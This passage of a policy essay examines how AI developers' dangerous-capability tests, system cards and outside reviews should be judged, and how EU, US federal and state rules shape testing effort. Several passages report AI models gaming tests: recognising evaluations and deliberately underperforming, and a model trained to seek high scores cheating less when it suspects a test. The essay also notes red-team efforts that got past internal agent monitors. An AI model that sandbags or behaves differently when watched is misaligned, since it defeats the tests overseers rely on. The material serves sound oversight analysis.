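After three failures the rows look almost the same, so the approver can't tell from the results which row applies. In this example, failed attempts can raise the approver's confidence to 90 percent only if fewer than 26 percent of dangerous capabilities are out of reach. After several failures, trying one new kind of technique is therefore worth more than repeating the old ones many times.

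Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that, even with good elicitation, relying on a negative result also means assuming that the testers thought of every way the model could do harm, and that a model that fails a simpler stand-in task can't do the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, because testers can have more access to the model than any criminal would. If the danger is a model acting on its own, testers have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and nobody knows how to show that they have.

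Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification isn't good enough. Since they think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, their rule would stop a lot of development. Requiring only the list would take little effort, and an approver could use it to decide what to check.

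### What to check in a system card or risk report

Developers publish test results in system cards, which come out with a new model, and sometimes in risk reports, which cover all of a company's models at intervals. A reader can judge the effort behind a negative result by asking these questions in order:

1. Which version of the model did the developer test, and is it the version that people will use?
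2. Were the safeguards on or off during the test?
3. What tools did the model have, and did the testers fine-tune it?
4. How many different techniques did they try, and how many times did they run each one?
5. How long did they have?
6. How well do people do on the same tasks, with and without the model's help?
7. Did the developer set its thresholds before it saw the results?
8. Which runs or answers did it leave out, and why?
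9. Who outside the company saw the data, and could the company change what they wrote?

### The version, the safeguards and the tools

A test of an early version can't find a capability that the model gained later in training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report that Anthropic published in August 2026, Mowshowitz notes that the company now reviews a model before its staff start using it. This review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and most or all of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Testing the latest version would delay its use, so a developer has a reason not to test it. The Chatbot Arena companies had a similar freedom, since they could test many private versions and publish one score.

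The report also covered a model that the public can't use. Anthropic called it Model 2 and described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time. Someone who read only the system cards of released models would not have known it existed.

A test with the model's safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, while a test with them off measures what someone could get by stealing the model or finding a way around the safeguards. A refusal to answer doesn't show that the model is unable to answer, so a developer that reports refusals as a lack of capability is overstating its result. If the developer lets anyone download the model, users can fine-tune it to remove the safeguards, so only tests without them are informative.

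A reader should also ask whether the developer's safeguards were working. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk after it noticed the gap.

The tools and number of attempts a test allows can greatly change its result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked whether AI capabilities improved faster around the time developers began training models to reason at length. Progress sped up on all its measures except WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. A safety test with the same limits could miss most of a model's gains.

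Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 2026, publicly available models used well could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate covers only tasks with easily checked results and assumes a budget similar to what the person would cost. It is based partly on the use of software the author wrote to help the models work through long tasks. The author's estimate for a 90 percent success rate was much lower.

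Neither source tested the same model on the same tasks with and without extra help, which would directly measure the gain from elicitation. A developer can make this comparison with few extra resources, and including it in the system card gives an approver a much better idea of what further effort might find.

### Attempts and time

Repeating one technique helps when results vary by chance. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of runs has a 60 percent chance of failing ten runs in a row. A criminal who could run it a thousand times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Reports should therefore give the number of runs as well as the success rate, and count repeats separately from new techniques.

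Testers can try only as many techniques as time allows. If each technique takes a day to do properly, three days without a finding would raise the approver's confidence from 70 to 82 percent in the independent case, and ten days would raise it to 96 percent. The reported cut in outside testers' access from weeks to days therefore greatly reduces how confident the approver can be when they find nothing.

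METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published details of one such check, on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026). Under an unpaid agreement, it had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days. It ran a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Because METR mainly read the results of tests that Anthropic had chosen to run, its check is less informative than ten days of independent elicitation would be.

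More time doesn't help if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread detailed instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended task. METR based this judgment on several kinds of evidence, and the 38 tasks alone could not have supported it.

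### Baselines, thresholds and missing answers

A score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Some developers run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. These studies need many participants because a small one can miss a real effect, just as a small drug trial can miss a side effect. If the model raises the share of beginners who complete a dangerous task from 20 to 40 percent, a study with 20 beginners in each group will find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

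To assess the danger that AI might take over AI research, Anthropic compares its models with its own staff. Mowshowitz describes CoBench, a test that asks a model to find the cause of problems that people at Anthropic have already solved. Model 2 solved 62.8 percent, and the company thinks 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. But Anthropic had removed the problems that an older model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably, so Model 2 would probably have scored higher on the full set.

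The choice of measure can also make a model look like a small step or a large one. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 1.5 points, a gap Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, the gap was 12.5 percentage points. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave it few general skills, so the index understates its abilities.

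Developers can revise their thresholds, so each threshold should be reported with the date it was set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable, but says the second threshold now considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, leaving out other ways it might help someone develop such weapons. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. Readers should still ask whether the model would have crossed the old one, and the developer should answer that in the same report.

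When a developer's tests become too easy, it has to rely on softer evidence such as staff surveys. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have become too easy. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

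On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The model was probably as safe as Anthropic said, but Anthropic had not done enough to show it when it published the report.

### Who saw the data

In a later version of the same review, METR noted that the February report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders can check such evidence only if the company gives them access. METR had already seen unredacted drafts when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and when it reviewed a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work (METR, 2026). It found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear.

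A developer can give outside reviewers access to data and still have a say over the text they produce. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 check before METR signed off on the final version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could veto or redact the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still matter, because readers don't know what the reviewers would have written without it or whether the company would have published a harsher review.

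The terms changed in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

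### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an outside evaluator can learn from access to a developer's internal data and staff, and how little of it the public may see. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

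Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace wouldn't have surprised them. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

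The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The result depends on several choices in the analysis:

| Choice | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The choice of models also matters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe.

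METR had more evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust, which is better than not knowing anything is missing. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

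Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has an early-warning threshold for AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, an Anthropic model crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public account of these risks, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

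The public version of the August report stated that AI had made research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

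A statement that the speed-up is below 2 doesn't distinguish 1.97 from 1.2, just as a certificate that reports only a pass doesn't show how close the product came to failing. Persuasion models predict that an applicant will prefer this kind of report when its result is close to a threshold. Anthropic also had room to choose among reasonable analyses of the data, some of which put the speed-up above 2 and others below it.

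But there is evidence that this wasn't concealment. Anthropic gave METR the private version and had its own reasons to think the central estimate was too high. One company's report can't show whether developers generally round in their own favour. An approver can avoid the problem by requiring any developer that reports being below a threshold to give its estimate and the range around it.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra notes that in a securities filing earlier the same week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

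### When developers do more than the models predict

If release is the default and nothing else is at stake, the basic model predicts that developers won't test. In practice they test a lot, and some invite outsiders to look for faults. METR has published a review of how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, with METR's recommendations and OpenAI's response. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier that year. Both attempts found new weaknesses.

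Mowshowitz thought Anthropic also disclosed more in August than it had to. Besides the filter gap, the report described AI agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and training mistakes that exposed the models' reasoning to grading. He had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected the company to reveal them, so the report somewhat improved his opinion of Anthropic.

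This fits the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, in which sellers disclose even fairly bad results because disclosing nothing looks worse. A company whose readers expect mistakes can gain by admitting them. The gain is smaller when readers are too trusting of companies that say nothing, as many people were in laboratory experiments.

Another explanation is that frightening results can be good advertising. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evidence of a model's skill at hacking or biology also shows investors and customers that the model is highly capable. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, worried that companies would publish alarming results, release the models anyway and teach everyone to ignore the tests. Advertising may explain why a developer publishes a high score on a hacking test, but not why one would admit to a broken filter.

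Testing also helps the developer. An outsider who gets past a monitoring system shows it what to repair, and a test like CoBench helps it decide how much work to give its models. In the example with seven failed attempts, suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost the developer three times what a release is worth, so catching one saves it twice that value. If each attempt costs 1 percent of the value of a release, the developer will protect itself by stopping after 13 failures instead of seven, even if no approver asks for more than 90 percent.

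Staff may push in the same direction, since people who work on safety may refuse to put their names to a weak test and can contradict their employer in public. After METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He also defended the redactions as commercially sensitive but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. The influence of staff is hard to separate from a company's concern for its reputation, since losing safety staff would damage that too.

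Anthropic's explanation is that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Giving evaluators access lets outsiders see more without making it public. A developer that needs to be believed should be willing to pay for this kind of verification, as in the example where the approver saw only the word "pass".

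These cases don't show how developers behave in general. Between October 2025 and November 2026, every company-specific review on METR's list concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies that allow outside reviews are probably more confident about what the reviewers will find, and a developer that looked for very little and let nobody check would leave little evidence of it. When a company has no outside review, an approver should ask for one before giving its negative results much weight.

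### Models that recognise tests

Testing effort helps less if a model can tell when it is being tested. In an example from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would sometimes write insecure code on purpose. Suppose a misaligned assistant does this on 1 percent of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise a test, it will behave well in all 1,000 and misbehave afterwards, so passing leaves the odds at 50:50.

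There is some evidence that models can do this. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. After the training, it cheated more on a set of coding tasks. When the testers presented the tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated much less, often reasoning that the evaluators wanted to see it hold back. Among the limitations of the August report, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

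A model with dangerous capabilities may recognise a test and underperform on purpose. For the approver, this is equivalent to a capability that no technique in use can find. If more than 26 percent of dangerous models behaved this way, no number of failed attempts to find the capability would raise the approver's confidence from 70 to 90 percent, even if the developer was honest. Developers can reduce the problem by making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and a system card should report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

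## Checking what current rules demand of AI developers' own tests

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires an AI developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Developers must write a plan for looking for serious dangers, follow it and report something about the results. The US government intervened in two releases in June 2026, before it had finalized its voluntary framework for testing models.

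In the models, a developer's choice of test depends on what happens if it runs no test, what minimum standard applies, if any, who sets the threshold, and who can see the test's design. The table compares the main rules on these points.

| Rules | Without a test | Minimum for the test | Who sets the threshold | Results the developer reports | Outsiders who see the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
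| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed | Testing is compulsory, approval isn't | State-of-the-art elicitation | Developer | Risk report to the AI Office before release | AI Office, and evaluators unless exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Release allowed unless the developer's own framework forbids it | None | Developer | Public summary by the day of release | Only those it invites |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | None | Developer | As in California | Only those it invites |
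| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | None | Developer | Published framework | An auditor, from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Release officially allowed | The government runs its own hacking test | Government, in secret | Access to the model for up to 30 days | Government |
| Company frameworks | Company decides | Company decides | Company | Whatever it chooses beyond the legal minimum | Reviewers it invites |

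### The European Code

The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Such a company doesn't have to wait for permission to put a model on the market, but it must first send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and what it has done about them, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

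Of these instruments, only the Code sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared this requirement with the practices of eight developers, lists the Code's examples, including more computing time, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Using different methods helps because repeated attempts of one kind tend to miss the same dangers.

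The floor sets a standard for effort but doesn't require any particular detection rate. The institute's comparison mentions biological and chemical tests with results reported as success within five attempts. At the 5 percent success rate from the previous section, five attempts would produce at least one success only 23 percent of the time. Developers also do much of the research that defines the state of the art, so the floor rises only as fast as they improve and share their methods.

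A company can avoid the stricter requirements in three ways. It can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). It must also normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and the other is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator.

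The "similarly safe" exemption rewards weak elicitation. Similar benchmark scores help show that two models are similarly safe, so a developer that gets low scores from a capable new model makes it look more like an older, safer one. Poor internal testing could then exempt the company from external testing. The exemption for companies that can't find outside evaluators has the same weakness as a null result, because the AI Office can't easily tell a company that searched hard from one that barely tried. The office could ask which evaluators the company approached, how much time it offered them and what it would have let them publish.

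The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now request information, get access to models and recall them. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (dates from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The threat of a recall, like liability, gives a developer a reason to find a danger before the Commission does. The threat does little for models that anyone can download.

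The models predict that companies that signed the Code will test at about the required minimum. They also predict that these companies will put most of their effort into what a report can show, such as tools and computing time, and less into what is hard to see, such as the testers' skill. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to check these predictions yet.

### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

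*California SB 53* (2025) requires an AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and decides whether to release a model. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish summaries of the assessments it made under the framework, their results and how much outsiders were involved.

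California's rules, like the earlier rule that a developer must run some test before release, leave the developer free to choose a test that every model passes. The developer sets its own thresholds, picks its own tests and writes the summary, and it doesn't have to report every run. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but has to explain, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

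The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer therefore can't claim to have run a test it never ran. Truthfully summarizing a weak test carries much less legal risk.

Punishing developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to trying ten elicitation techniques for each danger, and another's commits it to "appropriate testing". If both stop after seven techniques, only the first has broken the law.

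A developer can also change its framework at any time. It has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the text appears to let a company loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Requiring the explanation before the release would close this gap. The public still couldn't stop the release, but customers and reporters could ask about the change while the company could still reconsider.

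The duty to report on a new model applies only if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that reaches the same capability with less computing does not have to report. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definition of a covered model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), closely follows California's law. It bars large developers from releasing a model in the state, but only until they file a statement giving their addresses, main owners and contact people, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

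New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. If a release is worth $1 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.1% of that, so it would barely affect the developer's choice even if the state caught every violation. Damage to the company's reputation could matter more. The state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November 2026 (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

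New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements that would make developers safer or more open. It could probably use this power, without a new law, to make companies list every run of their main safety tests.

Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, 2026). The auditor must be experienced and must have access to all the material it needs (DLA Piper, 2026).

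An auditor with that access could discover that a company skipped a test or left out a bad result. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check each company against its own standards. A company with a vague framework should pass easily. An audit makes a company's promises more believable, which helps companies that promise a lot. A buyer or regulator who reads only that a company passed may not notice how little it promised.

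Two New York bills would go further. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would require the regulator to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028. If those standards included a detection rate, a company could no longer avoid violations by promising little in its framework. The RAISE Act 2.0, which two lawmakers proposed in late October 2026, would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The regulator could also limit the computing power that developers use for training, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's release in New York. Release would still be the default, because the state would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

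### Federal tests and federal pressure

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026)). Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before first releasing it to selected partners. The order creates no licensing requirement (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026)).

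The developer doesn't design this test or know its questions, so it can't prepare specifically for them. It also can't gain from running a weak test in private, except by using the results to decide whether to take part. But the government keeps the threshold secret too, and the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money. Without such assessors, nobody outside the government can check whether it kept to its threshold when a favoured company's model was close to it.

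The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but hasn't released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

The government has also acted outside the voluntary process. In June it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a move the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group the government had vetted (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the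 framework is voluntary in name only.

If developers expect officials to hold back an AI model when in doubt, the default has changed in practice, and Bayesian persuasion models predict better evidence. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't aim just above it, so a cautious one would leave a margin. This only works if developers believe the evidence decides the matter. If they think officials care more about politics or trade, they won't expect a stronger test to help.

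The informal default may not last either. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system unless an existing law authorized it or Congress passed a new one. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license organizations to audit large developers. The developers would hire the auditors themselves, so they could look for a lenient one unless the government checked the auditors closely.

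### What companies promise

A company can now violate state law by ignoring its own framework, so the details of these frameworks matter more than when the frameworks were purely voluntary.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research counts the progress that the company expects as well as the progress it has observed. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. Counting expectations makes a weak test less useful to the developer. A company can stay below a threshold that depends only on test results by testing less. When expectations also count, a low score isn't enough to show that the company is below the threshold if its own plans assume much faster progress.

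But forecasts are easier to skew than measurements, and outsiders can't check them without the kind of internal data METR saw. A company also has less to lose from crossing a threshold if it can decide for itself what it must do next. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence that the company is open than that it is restrained.

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now uses safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Inside the company, a model therefore stays where it is by default. The staff who write a safety case have some reason to be honest with its reviewers, since an unsafe release would hurt both groups.

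The company's threshold may still be too low for the public. In the earlier example, a dangerous release harms the public nine times as much as a safe one benefits it, so the public needs 90 percent confidence that a model is safe. If a dangerous release would lose the company only three times what a safe one earns, its leaders need only 75 percent. An honest internal review could then approve many models that the public would want it to refuse.

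Voluntary reporting standards address a different weakness, hidden test design. STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers how developers should report tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how they elicited the model's abilities and how well people do on the same tasks. It sets no minimum result. A developer can follow STREAM and still report a weak test, but a careful reader could see that it was weak. Developers with the weakest tests have the least reason to adopt STREAM, so an approver could treat a refusal to use such a standard as a warning.

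### Do evaluations help if nothing bars release?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI argue that evaluations do more harm than good under rules like these. A test protects the public only if a bad result stops something. Otherwise, they argue, evaluators give companies free testing and good publicity, and draw money and talent away from the campaign for binding rules. They also object that outsiders have to prove a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove its work is safe. They doubt that evaluators are independent, because companies control their access to models and the two groups often hire from each other.

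The basic model supports the first point. If 95 of every 100 models are safe and the approver can't refuse any, the approver gains 50 regardless of the test results.

Some facts have changed since campaigners first made this argument. Illinois has passed an audit requirement, the Code requires outside evaluations, and the European Commission can recall a model. The US government got OpenAI to limit a release, though it isn't clear that any outside evaluator's findings prompted this. Under new terms at Anthropic, METR's team can publish its conclusions without a company veto. But none of the three state laws bans a model because of a bad test result unless the company's own framework does.

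Defenders of evaluations reply that published results also reach customers, investors, courts and lawmakers, who can act without a ban. If test results led companies to withdraw half of the five dangerous models in every hundred, the public's gain would rise from 50 to about 73. But a test has to be strong enough to find those models, and a developer that can release anyway has little reason to run one. Customers may not help much either if most of the people at risk are not customers.

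Another reply is that lawmakers can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. Illinois' delay gives auditors until 2028 to learn how, and American drug regulation also became strict in stages, over decades. Critics answer that AI may be developing too fast to wait decades, and that preparation is wasted if the binding rule never comes. Events in New York and Illinois give some support to both sides. New York lawmakers passed an audit requirement and then dropped it during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center, but Illinois adopted one soon afterward.

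The strongest objection to a ban is that it would keep safe models off the market. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. RANE warns that restricting releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. In the example, if all 100 models were barred, the public would lose the 50 it gains by allowing them.

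That figure depends on how much harm a dangerous model does. Many of the critics worry about human extinction, a harm far greater than nine times the benefit of a safe release. Suppose the harm is a thousand times the benefit. The approver then needs 99.9 percent confidence and should refuse a model that it thinks is 95 percent likely to be safe. A test that passes every safe model would justify releasing that model only if it caught at least 98 percent of dangerous ones. To be 95 percent sure of that, the approver would have to see the test catch about 160 dangerous models in a row. Most of the dispute over bans therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is, which theories of persuasion can't determine.

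The theories show that a ban without good tests would achieve little if the approver is willing to be persuaded. As in the release example, an approver that sets no floor and accepts 90 percent confidence gains nothing. A ban needs evaluators who can tell a strong test from a weak one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading government evaluator, says its evaluations aren't comprehensive and aren't meant to label any system safe. If nobody can do better, a strict rule would stop nearly every advanced model, which some of the critics would welcome.
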